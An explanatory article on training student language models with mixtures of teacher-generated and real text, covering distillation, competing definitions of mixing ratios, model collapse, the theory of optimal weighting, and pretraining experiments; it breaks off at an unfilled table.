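# Training student models on a mixture of teacher-generated and real data

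## Teachers, students and ways of mixing data

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers usually train one on text that people wrote, such as web pages, books and computer code. They can also train it on text that another model generated, or on a mixture of the two. The model that generates the text is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The teacher's output is called synthetic data, and data that no generative model produced is called real data. The student's quality depends a good deal on the proportions of the mixture, which researchers state in ways that are easy to confuse.

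Developers use synthetic data partly because real text is limited. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) grows fourfold. Developers can repeat the same text, but the returns diminish quickly, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), and Kim and colleagues found that with enough repeats the model gets worse. Another reason is cost, since a small student that imitates a large teacher is much cheaper to run. Developers can also generate text that exercises a particular skill. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, give the example of the Phi models, whose developers used textbook-style synthetic text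 to strengthen reasoning and acknowledged that it can leave a model less well grounded in facts.

### From next-token prediction to distillation

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

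$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

At each position, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the average loss. Validation loss is the same average on text held out of training, and lower is better.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and reached a validation loss of 3.55. Mixing in synthetic text lowered the loss to 3.41, which means the model's average probability for the correct token (a geometric mean) rose from about 1 in 35 to about 1 in 30. They estimate that matching this small improvement with real text alone would take 48% more of it.

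The held-out text in these experiments is real, even when most of the training text is synthetic. So a student can copy its teacher perfectly and still score badly if the teacher's text differs from what people write. Validation loss is also averaged over all tokens, so it may barely change when a model loses some rare piece of knowledge.

Distillation means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. The idea predates large language models. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles, which combine the predictions of separately trained models, into single smaller models for devices with little computing power, such as hearing aids. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the technique and gave an explanation of why it works. A good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny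 chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. These probabilities contain information about how the classifier generalizes that the label "BMW" alone does not. In a speech-recognition test, Hinton and colleagues' ensemble of ten models raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single student distilled from it reached 60.8%. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to machine translation by training the student on whole sentences generated by the teacher.

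That last step created two quite different ways of learning from a teacher. Suppose the teacher, after some opening words, gives "mat" a probability of 60%, "sofa" 25% and "floor" 15%. A student that trains on the probabilities gets all three numbers at once. Its penalty at that position is

$$-\sum_k q(k \mid x)\,\log p(k \mid x)$$

where *q* is the teacher's probability for token *k* and *p* is the student's. A student that trains on text sampled from the teacher sees one word, say "sofa", and treats it exactly as it would treat a word from a real document. Averaged over endless samples, the penalty comes out the same, so sampled text teaches the same lesson with more noise. Text is easier to handle, however. A developer can store it, filter it and shuffle it in with real documents, and needs no access to the teacher's internal numbers. Training on teacher-written text goes by the name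 that Kim and Rush gave it, sequence-level distillation.

Kim and Rush trained a teacher, had it translate the source sentences of the training set, and trained the student on the resulting pairs. The best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. They generated the translations with beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences and returns the most probable one it finds, rather than by sampling. For German to English, a single such sentence accounted on average for 1.3% of the teacher's probability, so the student's training data left out most of what the teacher might have written. This did little harm in translation, but it is more worrying for general text, because beam search discards rare content. In their 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged; a lower temperature would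 have favored common tokens at the expense of rare ones.

### What teachers write, and which models serve as teachers

The simplest way for a developer to get data from a teacher is to have it generate text with no prompt. These texts are called unconditional samples, and Kim and colleagues used them in 2025. Their content comes entirely from what the teacher learned in training.

A teacher makes rephrased documents by rewriting real pages. Kang and colleagues had web pages rewritten in two styles, one clear and encyclopedic, the other a conversation of questions and answers. Rephrasing loses some detail, and in the 2026 experiments of Kim and colleagues, the average web document had 1,243 tokens while the average rephrasing had 708. But the content is still based on the original page. For new textbook-style text, by contrast, Kang and colleagues gave the teacher only topics drawn from web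 pages and asked for chapters with explanations, examples and exercises, so the facts had to come from the teacher.

A teacher can also supply labels for given inputs or solutions to given problems, such as those in mathematics. In the translation work, the source sentences were real and only the translations were synthetic. Kang and colleagues got markedly different results from rephrased and textbook-style text under the same training procedure, which is a good reason to distrust any claim about "synthetic data" that doesn't specify the type of data.

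Teachers vary just as much. In the older literature, the teacher is usually an ensemble or a higher-capacity version of the student, according to *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Larger teachers are still common. In 2026, Kim and colleagues used a teacher with 8 billion parameters for a student with 300 million. Such a teacher has trained on vastly more text than the 200 million real tokens available to the student, so its output can bring in outside knowledge, which makes it harder to tell what helped the student. Kim and colleagues raise this concern and give reasons to think that outside knowledge does not explain the whole gain.

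A teacher with the same size and architecture as the student avoids much of that problem if both train on the same real data. This is called self-distillation. The teacher adds no information beyond what the real data contains, so it is not obvious why this would help. An ensemble teacher can also be trained entirely on the student's real data. Kim and colleagues built one from eight 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training text.

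Finally, a teacher can be weaker than the student, meaning less accurate than the student would become if trained on real data alone. A small model trained well on the right data can be a stronger teacher than a large one that was not, so a weaker teacher is not necessarily smaller.

### Three meanings of "mixing ratio"

The ratio of real to synthetic data depends on whether repeated tokens are counted. Suppose a developer trains on 200 million real tokens for 16 epochs (full passes through the data) and on 3.2 billion synthetic tokens once. The ratio is 1:1 if every repetition counts, because the model processes 3.2 billion tokens of each kind, but 1:16 if each dataset is counted only once.

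Half of the tokens processed in training are synthetic, so 50% is a fair measure of the synthetic share. But the developer has only 200 million unique real tokens and 3.2 billion unique synthetic ones, so synthetic text makes up about 94% of the unique data in the same training run. The share also depends on how much each source counts in the training objective. If the developer halves the loss on every synthetic token, synthetic text supplies a third of the total weight, even with the same data.

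In symbols, let *R* be the number of unique real tokens, *E* the number of epochs on them, *S* the number of synthetic tokens, each used once, and *w* the weight of a synthetic token relative to a real one. The three quantities are

$$\frac{S}{R+S}, \qquad \frac{S}{ER+S}, \qquad \frac{wS}{ER+wS}$$

for unique data, training and objective respectively. The middle one is the most useful for comparing experiments, and the term "synthetic share" here means that: the percentage of tokens processed in training that are synthetic, counting repeats.

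The example is close to one that Kim and colleagues give, with 209 million real tokens. They state their ratios as batches of real data to batches of synthetic data, where a batch is the group of examples used in one training step. The best ratios they found were 1:3 for a same-size teacher and 1:9 for an ensemble, or synthetic shares of 75% and 90%. Because they held the real data at 16 epochs, a higher share also meant a longer run, with 13.4 billion tokens at 1:3 and 33.4 billion at 1:9. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) instead reports shares from 10% to 90% of a fixed budget of 21 billion tokens, so each added synthetic token replaces a real one. The same percentage therefore describes how much synthetic text was added to a fixed stock of real text in the first design, but how much real text was replaced in the second.

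Other conventions for reporting the mix are easier to misread. Kim and colleagues (2026) set a "mixing fraction" for each batch, but the stream they call synthetic also contains one copy of every real document. With 32 rephrasings per document, these copies make little difference, and a mixing fraction of 75% gives a synthetic share of about 71%. With a single rephrasing per document, the same setting would give about 27%, based on average document lengths. In time-series forecasting, *Does Synthetic Data Help?* (2026) counts synthetic examples as a multiple of the original real dataset, even in tests that withhold some of it. A ratio of 1 therefore means a synthetic share of 50% when the student gets all the real data, and 91% when it gets a tenth of it.

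Weights have a longer history than shares. Hinton and colleagues trained students on a weighted average of two objectives, matching the teacher and matching the correct labels, and generally did best with a considerably lower weight on the labels. Kim and Rush wrote the same compromise as

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

and found that α = 0.5 beat 0.9 when the student matched the teacher's word probabilities. Here the student can learn from both sources on the very same example, and a share of the data has no clear meaning. In a simple statistical fit, giving an example a weight of 16 is the same as including it 16 times. Neural networks train in many small steps, and for them the two can come apart.

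The effect of synthetic data can depend on its order in training as well as its share. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) compares runs that interleave synthetic and real data with runs that use all the synthetic data first. In its small language-model test, at synthetic shares of 30%, 60% and 90%, interleaving gave a higher validation loss than training on real data alone, and the harm was greatest at high shares. Starting on synthetic data and finishing on real data can reduce this harm. A given setup often has a best ratio of synthetic to real data, but that ratio is specific to the setup, including the order of the data.

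### One round of training, or many generations

So far the teacher has been fixed. It generates text, one student trains on that text, and any mistakes in it enter training only once. But the student can then become the teacher of another student, whose output trains another, and so on. Each round is called a generation, and one model's errors can become part of the next model's training data.

Models can get worse when they train on model output, often losing rare content first, and this decline is called model collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, reserve the term for decline over repeated generations. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, use a stricter mathematical definition, under which collapse occurs if the long-run error stays above some fixed positive amount however large the datasets are. Kang and colleagues,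 however, describe results from a single round of training as evidence on model collapse. None of these uses is wrong, but a finding under one definition may not hold under another.

What happens across generations depends on what goes into each new training set. Suppose that the first model trains on a million real documents and that every model then writes a million synthetic ones. By the time of the tenth model, the four standard workflows look like this:

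| Workflow | Training set of the tenth model | Real part |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | The million documents from the ninth model | 0% |
| Accumulate | The original million and all nine million synthetic documents | 10% |
| Fixed budget | A million documents drawn at random from those ten million | About 10% |
| Fresh data | A million newly collected real documents and the million from the ninth model | 50% |

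He and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps the original real documents and adds only the newest synthetic ones. This mixture would also be 50% real, but it would reuse the same million real documents in every generation. Fresh data adds new information about the world in each generation, whereas all the data in the other workflows derives from the first million documents. He and colleagues argue that fresh data is sometimes the only realistic option, because privacy rules such as California's can stop a company from keeping old user data.

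Under accumulation, the tenth model has ten times as much data as under replacement, so if it does better, the cause could be the surviving real documents or the larger training set. A fixed budget separates these two explanations by holding the size of the training set constant.

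## Why the best mixing ratio depends on how much real data there is

No single mixing ratio is best, even in the simplest case of one teacher, one student and one round of training. A flawed teacher can greatly help a student with little real data, but the same teacher can be useless or harmful to a student with a lot of it. A small problem in statistics shows why, and much of the theory on mixing extends it.

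### Estimating an average from two sources

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate an average, μ, and has *n* real measurements, each equal to μ plus random noise with variance σ². A teacher supplies *m* more measurements with the same noise variance, but centered on μ + *b*. The constant *b* is the teacher's bias, the part of its error that drawing more samples does not reduce.

The researcher averages each set separately and then combines the two averages, giving the synthetic one a weight *w* and the real one the remaining 1 − *w*. (This *w* is a share of the total weight, whereas the *w* in the earlier formulas was the weight of one synthetic token relative to a real one.) The noise in the real average has variance σ²/*n*, the noise in the synthetic average has variance σ²/*m*, and the bias shifts the combined estimate by *wb*. The expected squared error is therefore

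$$(1-w)^2 A + w^2 B, \qquad A=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad B=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

If the error is *A* with the real data alone and *B* with the synthetic data alone, the combined error is lowest when the synthetic data has weight *w* = *A*/(*A* + *B*). The combined error is then *AB*/(*A* + *B*).

A less careful method is to pool all the measurements and take one average, which sets *w* = *m*/(*n* + *m*). The table compares the options for σ = 1 and *b* = 0.1, when nine in ten measurements are synthetic.

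| Method | Error with 100 real and 900 synthetic | Error with 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Real data alone | 0.0100 | 0.000100 |
| Simple pooling (*w* = 0.9) | 0.0091 | 0.008110 |
| Best weight | 0.0053 (*w* = 0.47) | 0.000099 (*w* = 0.01) |

With the small dataset, pooling is slightly better than using the real data alone, and the best weight nearly halves the error. With the large dataset, pooling makes the error 81 times as large, and the best choice is to ignore the teacher almost completely. The teacher is equally good in both cases, with *b*² at 0.01, but the researcher's own estimate is a hundred times better with the large dataset.

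At the best weight, 1/error = 1/*A* + 1/*B*. Since σ = 1, 1/*A* is the number of real measurements, and 1/*B* is the number of real measurements that the synthetic set is equivalent to. The 900 synthetic measurements are equivalent to 90 real ones, and an endless supply would be equivalent to σ²/*b*² = 100. Those 100 would effectively double the dataset of a researcher with 100 real measurements, but add only 1% to the dataset of a researcher with 10,000.

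Pooling at a fixed synthetic share *p* does harm once *n* exceeds σ²/(*pb*²), which is about 111 here. A researcher who cannot set weights can still choose how many synthetic measurements to pool. The best synthetic share is σ²/(2*nb*²), which is 50% with 100 real measurements but only 0.5%, or about 50 synthetic measurements, with 10,000. With fewer than 50 real measurements, adding more synthetic data always helps.

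A ratio tuned in a small pilot can therefore be badly wrong at full scale. If the researcher used the same weight of 0.47 on the larger dataset, the error would be 23 times as large as with the real data alone.

### Predicting the best weight

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, start from almost the same example and extend it to regression, classification and neural networks. By surrogate data they mean any stand-in for the data of interest, whether a model generated it or it came from a different population. They train on a weighted sum of the average losses on the two datasets, with weight *w* on the surrogate data, and propose that the test error *R* approximately follows

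$$R(w) - R_* \approx w^2 S_\infty + \Big[w^2 (S_m - S_\infty)^{1/\beta} + (1-w)^2\, T_n^{1/\beta}\Big]^{\beta}$$

Here *R*\* is the lowest achievable error. *Tₙ* is the excess over *R*\* after training on *n* real examples alone, *Sₘ* is the excess after training on *m* surrogate examples alone, and *S*∞ is the excess that would remain with unlimited surrogate data. The exponent β describes how fast error falls with more data. When β = 1, the formula is the same as the one for the average, where *S*∞ = *b*².

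The formula is useful because its terms are easy to estimate. A developer trains some models on real data alone and others on surrogate data alone, fits a curve to each set of results, and can then predict the error for any mixture and weight. Jain and colleagues tested this on IMDB movie reviews, with Rotten Tomatoes reviews or Goodreads book reviews as surrogates. They also used CIFAR-100 as a surrogate for CIFAR-10, an image dataset that shares no pictures or labels with it, and data from 3,640 male cancer patients as a surrogate for data from 3,580 female patients. The predictions were good for most combinations. In the movie-review test, adding surrogate data always helped when it was given the best weight, but could make the model worse when it was simply pooled with the real data. None of these surrogates came from a generative model, however, so the experiments support the weighting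 method but don't measure how large a teacher's bias is.

In the formula for the average, the best weight is never exactly zero, so even wildly biased data should help a little. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, a classic result that when estimating three or more averages at once, pulling the estimates toward an arbitrary point by the right amount lowers their total error. In the example above, the best weight depends on *b*, and a researcher who knew *b* could simply subtract it. In practice *b* is unknown, so researchers try several weights and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out real data. The scaling law is an approximation, and Jain and colleagues expect it to be less accurate when β differs a lot between the two sources.

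In the example, the ratio of synthetic to real weight falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n* as real data grows. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, derive a slower decline for kernel regression, a flexible method of fitting curves. In their analysis, the best number of synthetic examples grows roughly as the three-quarter power of the number of real ones. Ten times as much real data calls for about 5.6 times as much synthetic data, so the ratio falls by a little under half. The exponent is a rough guide because they derive it by minimizing an upper bound on the error. They also predict that the error falls and then rises as the synthetic share increases, and they confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis.

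The best share of synthetic speech was high in one speech recognition study and low in another. *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026) kept the real speech at one hour and added synthetic speech. The word error rate fell from 24.6% with 1 hour of synthetic speech to 16.8% with 25 hours, a share of 96%, and then rose to 20.3% with 54 hours. Without any real speech, 25 and 54 hours both gave 22.1%, which suggests that the extra synthetic speech hurt by diluting the real hour. Giving the synthetic speech a lower weight might have avoided that. *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026) instead replaced part of a full real dataset. Synthetic shares of 10% and 30% gave error rates of about 8.5%, against 8.7% for real speech alone, and a share of 50% gave 9.3%. A 20% share did worse than real speech alone, so the small gains at 10% and 30% may be noise. The results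 of the two studies differ in the direction that the theory predicts, although one added synthetic data and the other replaced real data with it.

### The error floor in "Strong Model Collapse"

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask what happens when the whole dataset grows and the synthetic share stays fixed. They study linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from *d* input features by giving each feature a coefficient. Real and synthetic examples have the same kinds of inputs, but the teacher labels its examples using slightly wrong coefficients. The average squared difference between the teacher's labels and the right ones, leaving out noise, is *c*². When the number of training examples *N* is much larger than *d*, the test error is approximately

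$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + p^2c^2$$

where *p* is the synthetic share. More data shrinks σ²*d*/*N* but leaves *p*²*c*² as it was, so the error never falls below that floor. Simple pooling in the example of the average behaves the same way: of its error of 0.00811 with the large dataset, 0.0081 is the floor.

Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and write that as little as 1% of synthetic data can cause it. This is correct, but the floor at 1% is only one ten-thousandth of *c*², because the formula squares the share. In the example of the average, the floor would be 0.000001, and the researcher would need about a million measurements before it added as much error as the noise. "Collapse" here means that the model stops improving, possibly at a very good level, and it happens in a single round.

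Weighting does not remove the floor unless the weight on the synthetic data tends to zero as the dataset grows. Dohmatob and colleagues treat this as a failure of the method of Jain and colleagues. But there is no real conflict, since choosing the best weight means lowering it as real data accumulates, and the result is then never worse than real data alone. (The formula that Dohmatob and colleagues print for the best weight tends to 1 instead of 0. This looks like a slip, because minimizing their own expression for the error gives 0.)

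They also ask whether poor synthetic data harms larger models less. To vary model size in a problem they can still solve exactly, they pass the inputs through a fixed random layer and train only the coefficients applied to its outputs. When training examples outnumber these coefficients, poor synthetic data tends to harm a larger model more. When the coefficients outnumber the examples, extra size can reduce the harm but does not eliminate it. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* offers an explanation for the harm: a larger model can capture more of the true pattern, but also more of the teacher's errors.

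The evidence from language models is thinner. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on BabiStories, a set of 2.2 million simple children's stories, and had it write new stories from the same openings. They then trained students on mixtures of the two sets. Higher synthetic shares slowed the students' progress, but the curves had not flattened, and the researchers only predict that they eventually would, or that they would improve very slowly. To test model size, they trained students with 124, 166 and 204 million parameters on synthetic stories alone. The larger students had lower loss than the smaller ones below about 10 billion training tokens, but higher loss above 30 billion. This agrees with the theory but does not test it on mixtures. The "real" stories were also written by a language model, Mixtral, so the experiment compares a weaker teacher with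 a stronger one.

The floor also depends on mixing the two sources until the end of training. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* proves that putting all the synthetic data first removes it, even at the same share. The synthetic stage then only sets the starting point for the real stage, which gradually erases the teacher's bias. For a model with a single coefficient, the paper gives an exact condition. Synthetic pretraining helps if and only if

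$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m} < D^2$$

where *D* is the distance between the student's initial guess and the truth, and *b*, σ² and *m* again describe the synthetic data. More synthetic samples reduce the noise, but they cannot make up for a bias that is larger than the student's initial error. The benefit also fades as real data grows, because real data corrects a bad starting point as well.

In the paper's language-model test of this schedule, the result depended on how the teacher's text was sampled. Text sampled at temperature 0.9 helped the student, and helped more as the synthetic stage grew from about 25 million to 200 million tokens. Sampling at temperature 4 from very short prompts makes improbable words common. A student trained on that text did worse than one trained only on real text, even after the real stage.

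### When the teacher leaves things out

The teachers in these models give wrong answers, but a teacher can also omit rare things while being right about everything it writes. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) analyze this case in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*. They rank pieces of knowledge by how common they are and assume that the frequency of the item at rank *i* is proportional to *i*^(−β), where β now measures how quickly items become rare. Their teacher reproduces the *k* most common items in the right proportions and omits the rest. Real teachers come close to this when developers sample from them at low temperature or discard the least likely tokens.

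An item at rank *k* appears about once in *k*^β examples, ignoring constants. After roughly that many examples, the student has seen everything the teacher generates, and its error nearly stops falling. Rarer items occur only in the real part of the mixture. If the real share is π, the student needs about *k*^β/π examples in total before it starts to learn these items and its error drops again.

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-100. They made some of its 100 classes much rarer than others (β = 2), included only the 70 most common in the synthetic data, and set the share of real data at 6.25%. According to the formulas, the plateau should fall between 4,900 and 78,400 training images. The student learned the common classes quickly, then slowed down, and its accuracy on the 30 rarest classes rose mainly in the last phase. However, the synthetic images were distorted copies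 of real photographs rather than a model's output.

At the end of the predicted plateau, the mixture contains 78,400 images, of which 6.25%, again 4,900, are real. So in this model, learning about rare things depends on the number of real examples, and the synthetic ones neither speed it up nor prevent it. A developer who stopped at 30,000 images could easily think the plateau was permanent.

Wang and colleagues assume that a student's chance of getting an item right depends only on whether the item appeared in training. This assumption favors synthetic data, because a language model outputs probabilities, and if it learned such a mixture perfectly, it would give each omitted item only π times the probability it should have.

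### When nobody knows which data is synthetic

To weight synthetic and real data differently, or to train on the synthetic data first, a developer must know which examples are synthetic. Developers know this about text from their own teachers, but not about model-written text collected from the web. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, study learners that cannot tell the sources apart. In their setting, the latest model's output contaminates each new batch of data over many generations, so their rates do not apply to a single round, but their results help distinguish harm caused by the data from harm caused by the learning method. The best weight over many generations is a separate problem, which *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) works out for regression.

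The standard method is empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on all the data, counting every example equally. For estimating an average, this works at any synthetic share below 100%, but the error falls more slowly once more than half of each new batch is synthetic. Doubling the number of rounds is enough to halve the squared error when the share is below half, but at 90% it eventually takes about 32 times as many rounds. Giving extra weight to the original batch, which is entirely real, works better when nearly all the new data is synthetic.

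In classification, the standard method can get stuck on a wrong label. Suppose a rare input is missing from the first batch and the first model guesses its label wrong. If most later labels come from models, the wrong labels for that input may always outnumber the right ones, and the method learns the majority label. Amin and colleagues construct an algorithm whose error goes to zero at any synthetic share below 100%. It uses the previous model, which the learner still has: if a label in the new batch differs from that model's prediction, the label must be real. The proof requires error-free real labels and a known synthetic share, and it ignores how much computation the algorithm needs. Still, it shows that the standard method does not use information that could have prevented the harm.

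The majority rule also matters in a single round of training. A regression model averages conflicting labels, so any share of synthetic labels that conflict with the real ones shifts its prediction. If a flexible classifier sees the same input with the right label 60% of the time and the teacher's wrong label 40% of the time, it will choose the right label given enough data. Regression results therefore overstate the harm from teacher errors in tasks where only the top answer counts.

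### What carries over to language models

The theory keeps the teacher's bias fixed while real data grows, but a developer with more real text can also train a better teacher. If the teacher in the large version of the example has learned from 10,000 real measurements of its own, *b* is about 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the best weight goes back up to 0.47. The weight falls only when the student's real data grows faster than the teacher improves. The student in the 2026 experiments of Kim and colleagues has a much larger teacher, so it is in much the same position as the researcher with 100 measurements.

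A language model's bias also varies between abilities. The same teacher can be reliable on grammar and unreliable on rare facts, so the best share of synthetic data can differ between abilities too. In one test in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), adding synthetic documents kept improving the student's predictions of ordinary text, while most question-answering scores peaked at about 75 billion synthetic tokens. In larger runs, the best synthetic share was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. This compares only two models, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if larger models suffered more from synthetic data. The paper's explanation is that real text is better and should be repeated more, but repetition has diminishing returns, so synthetic text can still help.

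The error floor may also be much lower for text than for regression. In the regression models, real and synthetic inputs look the same, so the student must make a single prediction even where their labels differ. In a document, the opening sentences often reveal the source, and the student can adjust its predictions for the rest. Suppose a fraction *s* of the documents is synthetic and a student with unlimited capacity and data learns the mixture exactly. It then assigns any document at least 1 − *s* times the document's probability under real text alone. Its average total loss on real documents therefore exceeds the minimum by at most −log(1 − *s*). When 90% of the documents are synthetic, this bound is 2.3, or about 0.002 per token for a web page of about 1,200 tokens, which is negligible next to a validation loss of around 3.5.

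Actual students fall short of this ideal, and they spend capacity and training steps on imitating the teacher. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* tested students with 16 to 51 million parameters and found that a 90% share of teacher-generated text harmed the larger ones more at small and intermediate training budgets. But the students trained on this mixture saw only a tenth as much real text as the students they were compared with, which accounts for some of the harm. Kang and colleagues found no such degradation from rephrased text in much larger pretraining runs.

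Rephrased text breaks another assumption, because the teacher often works from the same documents that the student trains on. In the example of the average, suppose the teacher's measurements center on the average of the researcher's own *n* real measurements, plus the bias *b*. Both averages then contain any chance error in the real data, so combining them cannot reduce it. The expected squared error becomes *A* + *w*²*B*, so the best weight is zero.

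Synthetic text derived entirely from the student's own real data may help a language model, although the reasoning above implies that it never should. That reasoning relies on an average, which already uses all the information about μ in the measurements, whereas a language model does not learn everything it could from its training text. The student may learn something from a second wording of a document that it did not learn from the original, even after several epochs. If rephrased text helps, the benefit must come from this inefficiency in how neural networks learn, or from knowledge that the teacher acquired elsewhere.

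## Mixing ratios measured when real text is plentiful

Most pretraining experiments with more real text than the training budget can use have found that a substantial share of synthetic text helps. In this setting, every synthetic token replaces a fresh real one, so synthetic text helps only if the student learns more per token from it than from the real text it replaces. The finding differs from the example of the average, where a researcher with a huge supply of real measurements should almost ignore the teacher.

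One reason is that the example assumes the real data is centered on the right answer. Web pages are real data, but most developers want a model that can answer questions or read a scientific paper, rather than one that is best at predicting web pages. A rewritten page may be closer to that target than the original.

### Rewriting web pages

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rewrote passages in styles ranging from toddler's English to questions and answers. The students had 128 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on equal amounts of real and rephrased text. On eight tests of general understanding, the largest student averaged 49.4%, compared with 47.3% for a model trained only on real text, with twice as much of it. Maini and colleagues estimated that the rephrased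 text made training about three times as fast.

The paper also reports perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and can be interpreted as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Adding rephrased text improved perplexity on the Pile, a collection of papers, books, court opinions and other text. (The paper gives the average improvement as more than 10% in one place and about 50% in another.) On held-out C4 pages, however, perplexity was slightly worse, by less than 1, than with real C4 text alone.

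Maini and colleagues kept real text in the mixture so that the model would learn to handle typos and untidy writing, but they did not search over ratios to choose the 50% share. Training on rephrased text alone worked just as well as the mixture on the eight tests.

### More than 1,000 models

Kang and colleagues examined the share of synthetic text more systematically, training more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The real text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with no quality filtering. Mistral-7B wrote the synthetic text in the main experiments. For each type of synthetic text, they compared shares of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. They measured loss on Wikipedia articles and on 14 English parts of the Pile, leaving out code and mathematics.

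Rephrased text alone was no better than web text alone, but mixtures of the two beat both. With one-third rephrased text, a student needed 5 to 10 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss at larger data budgets. Mixtures with 33% and 67% rephrased text performed similarly, though the 67% mixture was marginally better as the amount of data grew and marginally worse as the models grew.

Textbook-style text did much worse. Training on it alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text alone. In models with 1 billion parameters, a mixture with 33% textbook-style text did better than pure web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and a mixture with 67% remained worse. The advantage of the 33% mixture also seemed to shrink in larger models.

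Kang and colleagues compared how often each token occurs in the training and test sets. Common Crawl was the closest match, so the mixtures' advantage did not come from resembling the test text more closely, at least in vocabulary. But every source had gaps, and tokens that were common in the test text and rare in training caused high losses. This may be part of why mixing sources helps.

The speed-up covers only the student's training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter teacher processes two tokens of source text for each token it generates. Generating one synthetic token then takes about 42 billion operations, while training a 1-billion-parameter student on one token takes 6 billion. If one-third of the training tokens are synthetic, the total rises from 6 to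 20 billion operations per training token, and a speed-up of 5 to 10 shrinks to between 1.5 and 3. A developer who reuses the text for many students, or for one much larger student, keeps more of the gain.

### How firm is the 30%?

Kang and colleagues trained about 400 further models to find the best share of each type of synthetic text more precisely. The models had 200 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 1 to 50 billion tokens. They report that the best share was consistently about 30% for encyclopedic rephrasings. For question-and-answer rephrasings, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs toward 30% in the larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

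The ten shares of synthetic text they list are 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100%. They define the best share as the one with the lowest loss, but none of these models trained on 30% synthetic text, so the lowest loss cannot have occurred there. Perhaps they interpolated, or averaged over several configurations. The statement that 30% generally beat the 50% used by Maini and colleagues has the same problem. If 20% had the lowest loss, the listed runs can only place the best share between 15% and 50%. If 50% did, they can only place it between 20% and 100%. Since 33% and 67% gave similar results in the main experiments, the exact figure may not matter much for rephrased text.

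The forecasts for larger scales are less certain still. Kang and colleagues fitted the loss after *D* training tokens as

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *B*, β and *E* are constants, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Fits to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an error of only 0.41%. But the researchers then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens, and similar curves for model size from 3 billion to 400 billion parameters.

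They also fitted the two effects together to estimate the lowest loss that each mixture could ever reach. The mixture with one-third encyclopedic rephrasings had the lowest estimate, and nearly every option had a lower one than web text alone, which they present as evidence against *Strong Model Collapse*. However, the options that beat web text include pure textbook text, which did notably worse in the actual runs. It might catch up eventually, but it seems more likely that the estimates are unreliable. The comparison is also an imperfect check on the theory, which assumes that the real training data and the test data come from the same source.

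*Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* reports that rephrasing helps less when the original text is of higher quality. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, so some of the benefit they measured may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a filter could do with much less compute. They also measured loss rather than performance on tasks, so a 30% share could be too low or too high for a developer who cares about question answering.

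### When the best share was zero

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and an OLMo model with 237 million on mixtures of 50 billion tokens. The real text came from Dolma, an open corpus of web pages, papers, code and books. The synthetic text was Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that the model Mixtral wrote from prompts based on web pages. The table gives the smaller model's perplexity (lower is better) and both models' accuracy.

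| Synthetic share | Average perplexity on 22 parts of the Pile | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Accuracy, 124M model (7 tasks) | Accuracy, 237M model (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
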